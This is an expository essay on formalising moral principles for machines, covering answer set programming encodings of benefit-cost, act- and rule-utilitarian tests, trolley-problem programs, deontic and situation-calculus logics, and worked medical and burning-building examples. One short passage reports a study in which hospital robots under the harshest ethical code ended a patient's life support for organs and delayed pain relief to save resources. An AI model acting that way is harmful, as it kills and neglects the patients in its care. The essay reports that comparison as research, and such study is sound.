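# Formalising moral reasoning principles for machine ethics

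## What is a formal moral principle, and why give one to a machine?

Machine ethics is a field of computer science and moral philosophy that studies how to make computer systems act in morally acceptable ways. In one branch, researchers write explicit moral principles in logic or program code, and the computer applies them to the actions open to it. A moral principle here is a general test that sorts the available actions into permissible and impermissible ones. It is formal when its notation has a fixed meaning, so that two people or programs that start from the same facts and values must reach the same answer.

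For a long time engineers had little need for such tests. *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report by Fisher, List and colleagues on a 2016 seminar of computer scientists and philosophers, describes two older ways of keeping machines safe. Engineers either confined a machine to a controlled setting, as with automated trains and factory arms, or gave it very little power over its surroundings, as with robotic floor cleaners. Neither approach works for a driverless car or a care robot, which has to move among people and choose between actions that affect them.

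### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

A machine can behave well without representing any ethics. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor gives the example of a cash machine, which must pay out the right amount and checks the customer's balance first. Its designers programmed those safeguards, but nothing inside the machine represents honesty. Devices that warn pilots when an aircraft is close to the ground are another example. Moor calls such machines implicit ethical agents.

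An explicit ethical agent has general principles or rules and uses them to work out what to do in various kinds of situations. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a chess program, which represents the board, determines the legal moves and computes a suitable one. Moor's scheme has two further classes at the extremes. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. A full ethical agent makes moral judgements and has consciousness, intentionality and free will; normal adult humans are the standard example.

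Moor recommended explicit agents as the goal for research, because full ethical agents might never exist and he thought implicit ones were too modest an aim. A built-in reflex covers only the situations its designers foresaw, but a principle can at least be tried on others.

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, fit this scheme awkwardly. They look explicit because they can state a principle and argue from it. But Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, argues that they approximate patterns in their training data rather than robustly follow rules, and that they often produce explanations after the decision. Moor had allowed that a neural network might acquire ethical knowledge through training, but according to Brophy, nobody can look inside such a network and find the reasons for a particular answer. Formal principles belong to an older tradition, in which somebody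 wrote the rule down and can point to the line that produced the decision.

### Three families of ethical theory

Moral philosophers commonly group theories of right action into three families: consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines, illustrates them with a scene on a subway in which teenagers are harassing an elderly man and a woman comes to his aid. A consequentialist judges actions by their outcomes, and approves because the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement. A deontologist judges actions by duties and prohibitions, and approves because people have a duty to help those in distress. A virtue ethicist starts from character, and approves because the woman showed benevolence and courage.

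Everyone agrees about the subway case, but they can disagree about a useful lie. *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) attributes the disagreement to whether the good or the right comes first. Consequentialists start with a theory of the good, which determines how good or bad each outcome is. From it they derive a theory of the right, which turns facts and values into verdicts on actions. Deontologists give the right priority, so for them a lie can be wrong even if it brings about the best available outcome.

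Consequentialism is the easiest of the three to compute with, because once every outcome has a number, moral choice becomes a comparison of numbers. Much of the mathematics also existed already. Fisher and colleagues point out that decision theory and social choice theory (the mathematical study of individual and of collective choice) contained formal versions of utilitarianism, the consequentialist theory that total well-being is what matters. Duties are harder to formalise. Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that each exception makes a rule longer, and that rules can conflict. Virtue is harder still to code, because an observer cannot infer character from a single action.

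The survey of machine ethics systems by Tolmeijer and colleagues lists 15 purely deontological systems, 9 purely consequentialist ones, a dozen hybrids and none that relies on virtue ethics alone. These counts do not support the claim, made by many writers, that most implementations have been consequentialist. Limarga, Song and colleagues, for example, cite the survey in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (2024) when they call consequentialism the dominant approach so far. Nearly all the consequentialist systems in the survey use act utilitarianism, which judges each individual act by its effect on total well-being.

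The picture is similar for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, list 12 deontological papers and 11 consequentialist ones. But they classed a system as deontological if it encoded social norms and then maximised a reward, and classed a paper as consequentialist by default if it mentioned no rules or norms. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a later review, reports that consequentialism has thrived under machine learning and that most of the deontological papers it found were theoretical analyses with no implementation. The safest reading is that maximising a number is a very common mechanism and that the number quite often encodes duties.

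### Value, principle, rule and verdict

Work on machine ethics often fails to distinguish terms that have different uses. For instance, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier give a single definition of "principle or moral value", with "Thou shalt not lie" as the example. A small domestic case shows why it is useful to distinguish the terms.

A smart speaker receives a message from its owner's doctor while the owner has guests for dinner. The speaker can read the message aloud, send it to the owner's phone, or hold it until the guests have gone.

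Privacy is a *value*, something worth protecting whose loss makes an outcome worse. Privacy alone doesn't determine whether a machine should read a message aloud, because the owner also wants medical news promptly. A *principle* is a general test, such as "an action is permissible if its good effects are at least as great as its bad ones". It refers to no particular situation, and it gives no answer until someone supplies the facts and the values. A *rule for one domain* is narrower, such as "never read out a medical message when anyone but the owner is in the room". Traffic law and the rules of the air are real examples, and Zhong and colleagues record that researchers have put both into machines. Such rules are quick to apply but give no answers outside their domain. A *verdict* is the answer in one case, such as "reading this message aloud, at this table, is impermissible".

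That verdict could have come from the principle or from the rule. In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) argue more generally that two theories can have the same deontic content, meaning they agree on every verdict, and still give different reasons. Even a long log of a machine's decisions may therefore fail to show which principle the machine applied. Whether a moral machine needs only to get its actions right, or the reasons as well, is an open question, which participants in the 2016 seminar raised but did not answer.

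### A principle as a selection function

An option is *permissible* under a given principle if the principle does not rule it out, and *impermissible* if it does. Several options can be permissible at once, and a permissible option need not be the best one. An action is obligatory only when every alternative is impermissible. This two-way division has no category for heroic acts beyond the call of duty, a complication that Dietrich and List set aside.

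Call the set of available options A. A principle then works as a *selection function* f, which takes A and returns f(A), the subset of permissible options. Dietrich and List call this a "rightness function". Limarga and colleagues apply it to plans, which are finite sequences of actions judged as a whole. The function takes the whole set because some principles can't be applied to an action in isolation. For example, we can't tell whether an action is the best one available without looking at the others.

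Suppose that someone has scored the good and bad effects of the speaker's three options on a single scale:

| Option | Good | Bad | Net score | Threshold test | Maximising test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read aloud | 5 | 8 | −3 | impermissible | impermissible |
| Send to phone | 5 | 1 | +4 | permissible | permissible |
| Hold until later | 2 | 1 | +1 | permissible | impermissible |

The threshold test permits any option whose good effects are at least as great as its bad ones. The maximising test permits an option only if no alternative scores higher. With g(a) for the net score of option a, the two tests are:

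- Threshold: f(A) = {a in A : g(a) ≥ 0}
- Maximising: f(A) = {a in A : g(a) ≥ g(b) for every b in A}

These are the bare forms of the benefit-cost rule and the act-utilitarian rule. The maximising formula refers to the other options, through b, and the threshold formula does not. For example, if the phone's battery is flat, only reading aloud and holding the message remain. Holding the message now passes the maximising test, which it failed when the phone worked, although nothing about holding it has changed. It passes the threshold test in both cases.

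The tests also give different results when every option is bad. Suppose the phone is flat and the guests are staying for the weekend, so that the delay would be long and holding the message scores −4. The maximising test permits reading aloud, at −3, as the less bad choice, while the threshold test permits neither option. Dietrich and List treat an empty selection as a moral dilemma and call a function that never returns one "dilemma-free".

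Empty selections also occur in published examples. In one version of their burning-building example, Limarga and colleagues rate a robot's plans by how many employees end up uninjured. Their maximising test permits five plans, all of which begin with evacuation. Their threshold test, which they label Hedonism, permits none, because it requires an improvement on the starting state. Nobody has been harmed at the start, so evacuating everyone safely only keeps things as good as they were. A selection function sorts options without choosing among them, so it does not determine what the robot should then do.

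A selection function can also represent principles that involve no scores. Dietrich and List borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which politeness forbids a guest to take the biggest slice of cake. The guest may take the medium slice when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but not when offered only the medium and the small. No fixed ranking of the slices reproduces this pattern, but a selection function can.

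### What formalisation offers and what it needs

Berreby and colleagues argue for formal principles partly by criticising earlier programs. In one, the programmers had stated directly which actions amounted to intentional killing, and a rule forbade intentional killing. The program gave correct answers, but the programmers had done the moral reasoning themselves. If a program instead derives its verdict from a description of events and a general principle, its assumptions are explicit, and a critic can object to a particular line. The derivation also explains the verdict, because a reader can trace which facts and which clause led to it.

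Separating the parts lets researchers hold the facts and values fixed, swap one theory of the right for another, and see which verdicts change. But Vishwanath and colleagues found that researchers generally compared their systems with baselines that had no ethics, and seldom with a rival theory. Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan report in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* that the field still lacks agreed standards for such comparisons.

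A formal principle also allows proof. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) argues that people want "hard guarantees" and forbidden actions settled in advance, and that adjusting a machine's utilities is not enough. Fisher and colleagues note that when the moral reasoning is symbolic, engineers can in principle verify mathematically that it works as intended. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that this guarantee assumes a correct and widely accepted specification already exists. A proof can show that a machine conforms to its principle but not that the principle is a good one, and Fisher and colleagues say nobody has a complete formalisation of common-sense morality.

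Moor expected philosophy to gain as well, because programming an abstract idea forces its author to refine it. The threshold test is a modest example. Someone who says that an action should "do more good than harm" may never have considered an action whose benefits and harms are equal. A programmer has to choose between ≥ and >, which determines whether that action is permissible.

All of this requires the program to have a description of the world: which actions are available, what each requires and what each causes. Berreby and colleagues put this knowledge into two models, one of actions and one of causes, which contain no ethics. Even a flat prohibition on lying needs such a description, since the program must be able to tell which utterances are lies. The kitchen speaker would have to recognise that a guest is in the room and that a doctor's message is private. Moor thought the lack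 of such common-sense knowledge was probably the most serious objection to the whole enterprise, and that explicit agents would do best in limited, well-defined settings.

A principle that weighs outcomes also needs values for them. The kitchen scores were made up, but a real system needs a source for its numbers. Limarga and colleagues face this problem in their burning-building example, where they concede that there is no straightforward way to weigh injured people against structural damage. One of their answers is to rank safety first and consider the building only when choosing among plans that are acceptable on safety grounds.

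## How is a moral principle written so that a program can apply it?

Berreby and colleagues used answer set programming, a form of logic programming, to write both their moral principles and the descriptions of the world that those principles need. The programmer writes facts and if-then rules, and software called a solver looks for answer sets, which are collections of statements that fit all the rules at once. As Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi explain in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), a program may have no answer sets or several, each representing a possible solution.

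### Four models

The framework has four parts:

| Model | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Action model | the actions performed, the facts at the start, and a list of events with their preconditions and effects | an event trace: what happens and what is true at each time point |
| Causal model | the event trace and the same list of events | a causal trace: which events and facts are consequences of which |
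| Theory of the good | the events, and the rights or values that matter, with their weights | a rating of each event as good or bad, and by how much |
| Theory of the right | the causal trace, plus any ratings, duties or aims that the principle refers to | a verdict on each action |

The action model uses a version of the event calculus, a logical notation for recording what happens when and what is true as a result. A *fluent* is a fact that can change over time. Most fluents persist, so an opened door stays open until an event closes it. Berreby and colleagues added fluents that last for only one time point. They also added automatic events, which happen as soon as their preconditions hold, without anyone choosing them. For example, giving a patient a drug is an action, while the patient's recovery is an automatic event.

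The action model and the causal model represent a death as an event with a time, preconditions and effects, without marking it as bad. This separation lets researchers change the theory of the right without changing the facts. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022), a successor to the 2017 framework, gives another reason for it, taken from the legal scholar Richard Wright. To decide whether someone is liable for an injury, a court identifies conduct that might be wrongful, establishes whether that conduct contributed to the injury, and considers whether other causes reduce the liability. Only the second step is purely factual, and Wright complained that people often confuse it with the question of responsibility. A moral program would make the same mistake if its account of causes depended on who deserved blame.

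Some principles don't need the theory of the good. To apply a flat ban on killing, for example, the program only has to establish whether an action leads to a killing.

### A medical scenario

Berreby and colleagues illustrate the framework with a doctor who has three experimental treatments for a disease that is very hard to live with. The results for every 100 patients are:

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Cured minus killed |
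|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | +5 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | +20 |

Thirty of Gamma's 50 cured patients survive only because each also receives an organ from one of the 30 patients who died. In the code, giving Gamma therefore cures only 20 patients directly. A separate line states that deaths in the Gamma group have a positive impact on an equal number of patients, and the program derives the other 30 cures from that line.

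The doctor simulates each treatment separately on a group of 100 patients.

### Tracing Alpha through the models

The programmer starts the action model by stating that Alpha exists, which is the only precondition for giving it, and that the doctor gives it at time 0. The listed effects of giving Alpha are a positive impact on 15 patients, a negative impact on 20 and no impact on 65. These three fluents hold at time 1, and each is the precondition of an automatic event. In the event trace, 15 patients therefore recover at time 1, 20 die and 65 stay as they were. "Positive impact" and "negative impact" are only names here, not moral ratings, and renaming them consistently would not change any verdict.

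The causal model then links these entries. One of its rules, slightly simplified, is:

```
consequence(Event, Fact) :-
    occurs(Event, Time),
    effect(Event, Fact),
    holds(Fact, Time+1).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and the commas between conditions mean "and". The top line is the conclusion, that a fact is a consequence of an event. The three lines below it require that the event occurred at some time, that the fact is one of the event's listed effects, and that the fact is true one step later. By this rule, the negative impact on 20 patients is a consequence of giving Alpha. Another rule makes an event a consequence of its preconditions, which links the negative impact to the 20 deaths. The program joins these links and derives that giving Alpha led to 20 deaths, a conclusion the programmer never wrote down.

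In the theory of the good, the doctor recognises one value, helpfulness. Curing displays it, killing displays its opposite, and leaving a patient unchanged displays neither. Every patient and the value itself have a weight of 1, so the cures add 15 and the deaths subtract 20, which gives Alpha a total of −5.

The theory of the right turns that total into a verdict. In simplified form, the benefit-cost rule is:

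```
impermissible(Action) :- total(Action, N), N < 0.
permissible(Action) :- action(Action), not impermissible(Action).
```

The top line makes an action impermissible if its total, N, is below zero, as Alpha's is. The bottom line makes an action permissible if the program has not derived that it is impermissible. That condition fails for Alpha, so Alpha gets only the verdict "impermissible".

### Permissible unless shown otherwise

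The word `not` in the bottom line means "the program has failed to derive that", which is weaker than "it is false that". Logicians call this *default negation*. In all eight principles in the framework, one or more rules derive that an action is impermissible, and a closing rule uses default negation to permit everything else.

Defaults suit moral rules because most moral rules have exceptions. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, take an example from Plato's *Republic*. People ought to return what they have borrowed, but not if it is a weapon whose owner has since gone mad. In classical logic, adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion, but in default reasoning, learning that the owner has gone mad can cancel the conclusion that the borrower ought to return the weapon.

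Default permission can give the wrong verdict when a fact is missing. If someone deletes the line about Alpha's negative impact on 20 patients, the program no longer derives any deaths, Alpha's total rises from −5 to +15, and the benefit-cost rule permits Alpha. The program gives the same verdict for a treatment that kills nobody and for one whose deaths nobody entered. It also permits any action with no recorded effects.

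A misspelling can cause the same problem. In the printed code for the doctrine of double effect, a test for acts with both good and bad effects, one line refers to the benefit-cost rule as `benefitsCosts`, but the rule is named `benCosts`. As printed, this line would never apply, and the doctrine would permit Alpha by default. The published results list Alpha as impermissible under the doctrine, so the names presumably matched in the program that Berreby and colleagues ran.

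Default negation also affects the theory of the good. Berreby and colleagues ran the scenario again with a right to life in place of helpfulness. In their theory of rights, an event that involves people is good with respect to a right unless the program can derive that it negates the right. The 65 patients whom Alpha leaves unchanged therefore count as a good result, and Alpha's total rises from −5 to +60.

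Answer set programming has another kind of negation that allows more caution. Gelfond and Lifschitz introduced it in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases* (1991), because traditional logic programs could not deal directly with incomplete information. Programmers write it as `-p`, and it holds only if the program can derive that p is false. If a program contains nothing about p, then `not p` is true and `-p` is false, as Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*. A cautious programmer could therefore write:

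```
permissible(Action) :- action(Action), -harmful(Action).
```

Under this rule, an untested treatment is not permissible until someone shows that it is harmless. But a machine with incomplete information may then have no permissible option.

Gupta and colleagues build similar caution into prohibitions. They write "p is forbidden" as `:- not -p`, a constraint that discards any answer set in which the program cannot derive that p is false. If nobody knows whether a treatment kills, this kind of ban on killing rules the treatment out, whereas the ban in Berreby and colleagues' code allows it. Anyone who encodes a principle has to choose between the two, and ordinary English statements of the principle rarely specify which to use.

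### Verdicts written in by hand

*Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, by Pereira and Saptawijaya, describes the program that Berreby and colleagues criticise for its hand-written verdicts on intentional killing. The program deals with the trolley problem, a family of cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the Bystander case, someone can throw a switch to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the Footbridge case, someone can stop the trolley by shoving a man in front of it. Most people accept throwing the switch and reject shoving the man.

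The program labels each outcome `i_kill` for an intentional killing or `ni_kill` for an unintentional one. A longer version of *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* also gives the moral constraint, `falsum <- intentional_killing`, which discards every scenario labelled `i_kill`.

Berreby and colleagues also object that the program has no account of causes, so it gives no basis for discussing responsibility. Each new scenario also needs a new program, even when it has a lot in common with an old one.

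The complaint about hand-written verdicts is fair for the Bystander code, in which the programmers attach `ni_kill` directly to throwing the switch. It is less fair for the Footbridge code, where the label depends on what stops the trolley. The killing is intentional if a human being stops it, but not if a rock does. Pereira and Saptawijaya use almost the same pair of rules in five of their six cases. Their code therefore contains a general test of whether someone's body is the means of saving the five, but they wrote it again for each case.

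In the 2017 framework, the program derives this kind of fact from the causal trace. Gamma's 30 deaths lead to 30 of its cures, which is enough for the program to treat the deaths as a means. *Conterfactual in Critical Morality* (2015) uses a different test, in which a harm is a means to a goal if the goal would have failed without the harm. By that test, civilian deaths are a means when an army bombs civilians to terrorise the enemy into ending the war, but a side effect when it bombs a military target near civilians.

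Berreby and colleagues still leave some judgement to the programmer, who states the doctor's aim directly. They acknowledge that their program handles intention only implicitly.

Moral judgements can also enter the description of the facts. Sarmiento and colleagues point out that some trolley programs list a death as a direct effect of pulling the lever, which makes pulling it much like shooting someone. Other programs compare the states before and after, and attribute every difference to the agent. If a hitman shot one of the people on the track before the trolley was diverted, such a program would attribute that death to the person at the lever. Sarmiento and colleagues recommend that the lever directly affect only the trolley's movement, and that the program derive any deaths from a chain of events.

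That approach depends on a good test of causation, and the 2017 test is fairly crude. The `consequence` rule doesn't check whether a fact was already true, so pressing the switch of a lamp that is already on would count as a cause of the light. Sarmiento and colleagues record only the effects that change something, and they adopt Wright's test, under which a condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome.

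In one example, two factories discharge wastewater into a lake, and either discharge is enough to cut off a village's drinking water. Under Wright's test, the loudspeaker factory is the only cause if it discharges first, and both factories are causes if they discharge at once. Under the more familiar "but for" test, something is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. Neither factory meets that test in either version, because the other's discharge would have been enough.

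### What other languages can express

**The situation calculus.** Berreby and colleagues judge one action per simulation and leave plans of several actions to future work. Limarga and colleagues judge such plans using the situation calculus, in which a situation is a history of actions. The starting situation is s₀, the situation after an evacuation is do(evacuate, s₀), and putting out the fire next leads to do(extinguish, do(evacuate, s₀)). A fluent, which is a fact that can change, is true after an action if the action made it true, or if it was already true and the action did not make it false.

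Each plan has its own history, so a single formula can compare all of them. The order of actions also matters. In Limarga and colleagues' burning building example, employees get hurt unless the robot evacuates them immediately, so evacuating them before putting out the fire leads to a different result from the reverse order. A program that judged the two actions separately could miss this.

Their principles have no causal trace and evaluate a plan by its final state, which is close to the shortcut that leads to the mistake about the hitman. The rules about harm partly avoid this problem because they don't count a harm against a plan if every available plan leads to it. For example, if nobody could have saved the hitman's victim, the death doesn't count against any plan.

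**Knowledge.** The basic situation calculus represents what is true but not what the agent knows. Suppose that a blood test would show which patients Alpha will kill. The test cures nobody, so a rule that scores only the patients' final state gives the doctor no credit for running it. An extension of the situation calculus adds a relation between situations, which holds between s′ and s if an agent in s cannot rule out being in s′. The blood test lets the doctor rule out more situations. A principle can then take account of what the doctor knew as well as what happened.

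**Deontic logic.** In the programs described so far, "impermissible" is a label for actions. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, has operators that apply to whole statements. In the standard version, as *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) defines it, O p means that p is obligatory. A statement is forbidden if its negation is obligatory, and permissible if its negation is not obligatory.

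These operators make it possible to state duties that apply only after someone has broken another duty, but the standard version handles them badly. Claßen and Delgrande, in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, give the example of a household robot that ought not to touch an antique vase. If it has to move the vase, it ought to do so gently. Suppose that the robot does move it:

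1. It follows that the robot ought to move the vase gently.
2. Moving the vase gently entails touching it.
3. In standard deontic logic, anything that an obligatory act entails is also obligatory.
4. So the robot ought to touch the vase, which contradicts the original duty.

Claßen and Delgrande avoid the contradiction by adding conditional obligations to the situation calculus. The obligations rank possible futures from more to less ideal. Leaving the vase alone can rank above moving it gently, which ranks above moving it roughly. Dividing actions into permissible and impermissible cannot express this ranking, because both ways of moving the vase would be impermissible. Claßen and Delgrande also show how to translate the obligations into an ordinary situation-calculus theory, so that existing planning software can apply them.

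**Logics of agency.** STIT logics have an operator for "the agent sees to it that p". Sarmiento and colleagues say that these logics relate an agent to states of the world, while action languages such as their own relate events to one another. They prefer events for studying causes, but grant that STIT logics deal more easily with what agents know, which matters for responsibility.

Dyoub and colleagues write that deontic logics suit systems of laws but not consequentialist theories, though one project in their survey suggests that the division is less sharp. The project compared ethical codes for hospital robots using a utilitarian deontic logic that the philosopher John Horty had built on a logic of agency. Under the harshest code, the robots ended one patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people and delayed another patient's expensive pain relief to save resources. Under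 the most benevolent code, they did neither.

**Quantified modal logic** combines "all" and "some" with operators for necessity and possibility. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim redefine the operators, so that ◇S means that the agent can rationally believe S. They judge an action together with the agent's reasons for it, and they can refer to everyone else who has the same reasons. For instance, a customer steals a watch because she wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole watches, the shop would lock its watches up, so she cannot rationally believe that she would still get away with it. Her plan therefore fails Hooker and Kim's test.

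### One principle in two languages

Limarga and colleagues write act utilitarianism as a maximising test for plans:

EP(Π, s₀) = {π in Π : goodness(π) ≥ goodness(π′) for every π′ in Π}

Here Π is the set of available plans, and goodness(π) is the value of the state in which plan π ends. Hooker and Kim write the principle for an action A that agent a performs for reasons C. The action satisfies it only if:

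◇ ∀A′ ( u(A(a), C(a)) ≥ u(A′(a), C(a)) )

The function u gives the total net expected utility of an action, and ∀A′ means "for every alternative action A′". The two formulas look much alike apart from the diamond, since each compares an option with all its alternatives.

The diamond makes the principle more permissive. Suppose the trial data are ambiguous, and a careful doctor could believe either that Beta is the best treatment or that Gamma is. Limarga and colleagues' formula needs one score for each treatment, so it permits only the treatment with the higher score, unless they tie. Hooker and Kim's formula permits both, because the doctor can rationally believe either one to be the best.

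The formulas also differ in which alternatives they include. In Limarga and colleagues' formula, Π contains every plan the agent can carry out that reaches an acceptable goal. Hooker and Kim include only actions that pass their separate tests of generalisability and respect for autonomy. Suppose Gamma fails the autonomy test because the patients agreed to the trial but not to organ removal. Hooker and Kim's formula then excludes Gamma, and Beta satisfies the utilitarian principle with a net gain of 5 lives. Under Limarga and colleagues' formula, Beta fails because Gamma's net gain is 20, unless someone has already removed Gamma from Π.

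Hooker and Kim's version is much harder to automate. A program can compute the goodness of each plan in a finite list and pick the plan with the highest score, but no comparable procedure determines what an agent can rationally believe. Hooker and Kim leave that judgement to the human programmer.

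## How do benefit-cost and act-utilitarian rules reach their verdicts?

Both rules start from the same number, the total value of an action's consequences. In the program by Berreby and colleagues, the theory of the good rates each effect of an event by multiplying the number of people involved (n), the weight of their group (t) and the weight of the value at stake (m). The weight of an event e is:

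w(e) = sum of n × t × m over its good effects − sum of n × t × m over its bad effects

The total for an action a adds up the weights of all the events that the causal model traces to it:

g(a) = sum of w(e) over every consequence e of a

In the medical scenario, every weight is 1, so the totals are cures minus deaths, which gives −5 for Alpha, +5 for Beta and +20 for Gamma.

### One total, two tests

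The benefit-cost clause, which ruled out Alpha, makes an action a impermissible if g(a) < 0. Under the act-utilitarian rule, a is impermissible if some available action b has g(b) > g(a). Slightly simplified, the act-utilitarian clause is:

```
impermissible(act_utilitarian, Action) :-
    total(Action, N), total(Other, M), N < M.
```

To judge Beta by the benefit-cost rule, the program needs only Beta's own total, +5, and permits the treatment. To judge Beta by the act-utilitarian rule, it looks for any action with a higher total, finds Gamma, and concludes that Beta is impermissible. The verdicts therefore depend on the available actions in different ways:

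| Available actions | Benefit-cost rule permits | Act-utilitarian rule permits |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, Beta, Gamma | Beta, Gamma | Gamma |
| Alpha, Beta | Beta | Beta |
| Alpha | nothing | Alpha |
| Alpha, no treatment | no treatment | no treatment |

If Gamma is no longer available, Beta becomes permissible under the act-utilitarian rule. Alpha remains impermissible under both rules, and Beta remains permissible under the benefit-cost rule.

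A maximising rule compares only the listed actions, so it can permit a harmful one if better options are missing. If Alpha is the only action on the list, the act-utilitarian rule permits it, although it kills five more patients than it cures. Berreby and colleagues did not list "give no treatment" as an action, but a real doctor can usually send the patients home, which has a total of 0 and is better than Alpha.

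According to Berreby and colleagues, principles that compare actions yield a unique permissible action. This holds in their example, but their clause allows ties. Suppose a fourth treatment, Delta, cures 20 patients and kills nobody. Its total is +20, the same as Gamma's. Neither total is lower than the other, so the program permits both.

Under act utilitarianism, an act can be permissible without being obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* gives Hector-Neri Castañeda's (1968) formula that an act is obligatory if and only if it brings about a greater balance of good over bad than any alternative. When Gamma and Delta tie, neither is obligatory, though the doctor must give one or the other.

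Castañeda thought this formula led to a contradiction. Suppose the best thing a doctor can do is to give Gamma and then monitor the patients. Doing both is obligatory, so it seems to follow that each part is obligatory. But giving Gamma does not bring about a greater balance of good than giving Gamma and monitoring, so by the formula giving Gamma is not obligatory.

A program can avoid the problem if its options exclude one another. Limarga and colleagues do this by comparing whole plans. In their burning-building example, "evacuate" and "evacuate, then extinguish the fire" are separate plans, and the robot can carry out only one. When the score includes damage to the building as well as injuries, the shorter plan is impermissible, even though the permissible longer plan also includes evacuating people.

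### What "benefits outweigh costs" leaves open

Berreby and colleagues write that an action is permitted only if it is "overall beneficial", but their code forbids an action only if its total is negative. The two rules differ when the total is zero, so the written rule forbids a treatment that cures 20 patients and kills 20, while the code permits it.

A benefit-cost rule can require an action's benefits to exceed its harms, or only to be at least equal to them, and neither version is clearly right. The looser test permits a treatment whose benefits only equal its harms, which is hard to call beneficial. But the stricter test forbids every action that makes no difference to anyone, such as a doctor humming in an empty corridor. The looser test seems better for a rule that covers all of an agent's behaviour, and the stricter one for a rule that covers only risky interventions, where someone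 ought to show a benefit before going ahead.

**The name and the comparison.** Limarga and colleagues cite Berreby and colleagues' rule and formalise it as:

EP(Π, s₀) = {π in Π : goodness(π) > goodness(∅)}

Here ∅ is the empty plan, which contains no actions and so ends in the starting state s₀. A plan with no net effect therefore fails. This matches Berreby and colleagues' prose but not their code.

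Limarga and colleagues call the rule "Hedonism", which usually refers to a theory of the good in which only pleasure is good in itself. The formula doesn't mention pleasure, and in the burning building it counts uninjured employees. A hedonist could also reject the formula and maximise pleasure instead. Loose labels are a wider problem in this literature. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, found that many papers refer to "consequentialism" or "deontology" without specifying which version they mean.

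Benefits and harms are changes, so a program has to measure them against a baseline. The two obvious baselines are the state before the action and the state that would result from doing nothing, and they can lead to opposite verdicts.

Suppose a patient's health is now 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In a month it will be 20 without treatment and 40 with it.

| Baseline | Calculation | Verdict on treatment |
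|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 40 − 50 = −10 | impermissible |
| Doing nothing | 40 − 20 = +20 | permissible |

The opposite mistake is to permit a harmful treatment. Another patient starts at 50 and will reach 90 without treatment but only 70 with it. The treatment is permissible when compared with the starting state, because the patient gains 20, but impermissible when compared with doing nothing, because it leaves the patient 20 worse off. In both cases, doing nothing is the better baseline for judging what the treatment contributes, because using the starting state means blaming or crediting the doctor for the natural course of the disease.

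Limarga and colleagues' threshold rule oddly permits no plan in the burning building because it compares each plan with the empty plan. In the basic situation calculus, facts change only when an action happens, so the empty plan represents a world in which the fire does not progress, rather than one in which the robot stands by while people get hurt. If a programmer added an explicit "wait" action that led to injuries and used its result as the baseline, every plan that begins with evacuation would pass when the score counts uninjured employees.

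Berreby and colleagues' program has no explicit baseline. It adds up the events that it traces to the action, so the baseline depends on how the programmer describes the treatment. With the same benefit-cost clause, the treatment's total is positive if the listed effect is "slows the decline" and negative if it is "health falls by 10".

The act-utilitarian rule avoids this difficulty because changing the baseline subtracts the same number from every option's score, which leaves their order the same. Treatment scores 40 and doing nothing scores 20 if we measure from zero. The scores are −10 and −30 if we measure from the starting state, and 20 and 0 if we measure from doing nothing. Doing nothing still has to be on the list of options, but it needs no special status.

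### Judging rules instead of acts

Berreby and colleagues describe rule utilitarianism in two steps. We first find out whether a rule would lead to the best overall consequences if all or most people followed it. We then permit an act only if such a rule allows it. If "do not steal" is such a rule, stealing is wrong even when a particular theft would do more good than harm.

Their code does something different. In simplified form:

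```
count(Rule, N) :- instance(Action, Rule), total(Action, N).

rule_total(Rule, Sum) :- rule(Rule), Sum = #sum[ count(Rule, N) = N ].

impermissible(rule_utilitarian, Action) :-
    instance(Action, Rule), rule_total(Rule, Sum), Sum < 0.
```

The program adds up the totals of all the actions that fall under a rule and forbids all of those actions if the sum is negative. In the medical scenario, the doctor regards all three treatments as instances of one rule, "uncertain cures". The sum is −5 + 5 + 20 = +20, so the program permits all three, including Alpha, because Gamma's benefits make up for Alpha's harm.

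This is a benefit-cost test applied to a group of actions. The stated theory requires finding the rule that would do best, but the code never compares rules. "Give whichever treatment has the highest net number of cures" would be a better rule than "give uncertain cures". Applied to three groups of 100 patients, it would gain 60 lives, while giving one treatment to each group gains 20. If these two rules were the only ones considered, the stated theory would therefore rule out Alpha and Beta.

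To make the program compare rules, the programmer would have to specify which rules are alternatives for the same situations. "Keep your promises" and "do not steal" apply to different situations, so it would be absurd to drop the one with the lower total.

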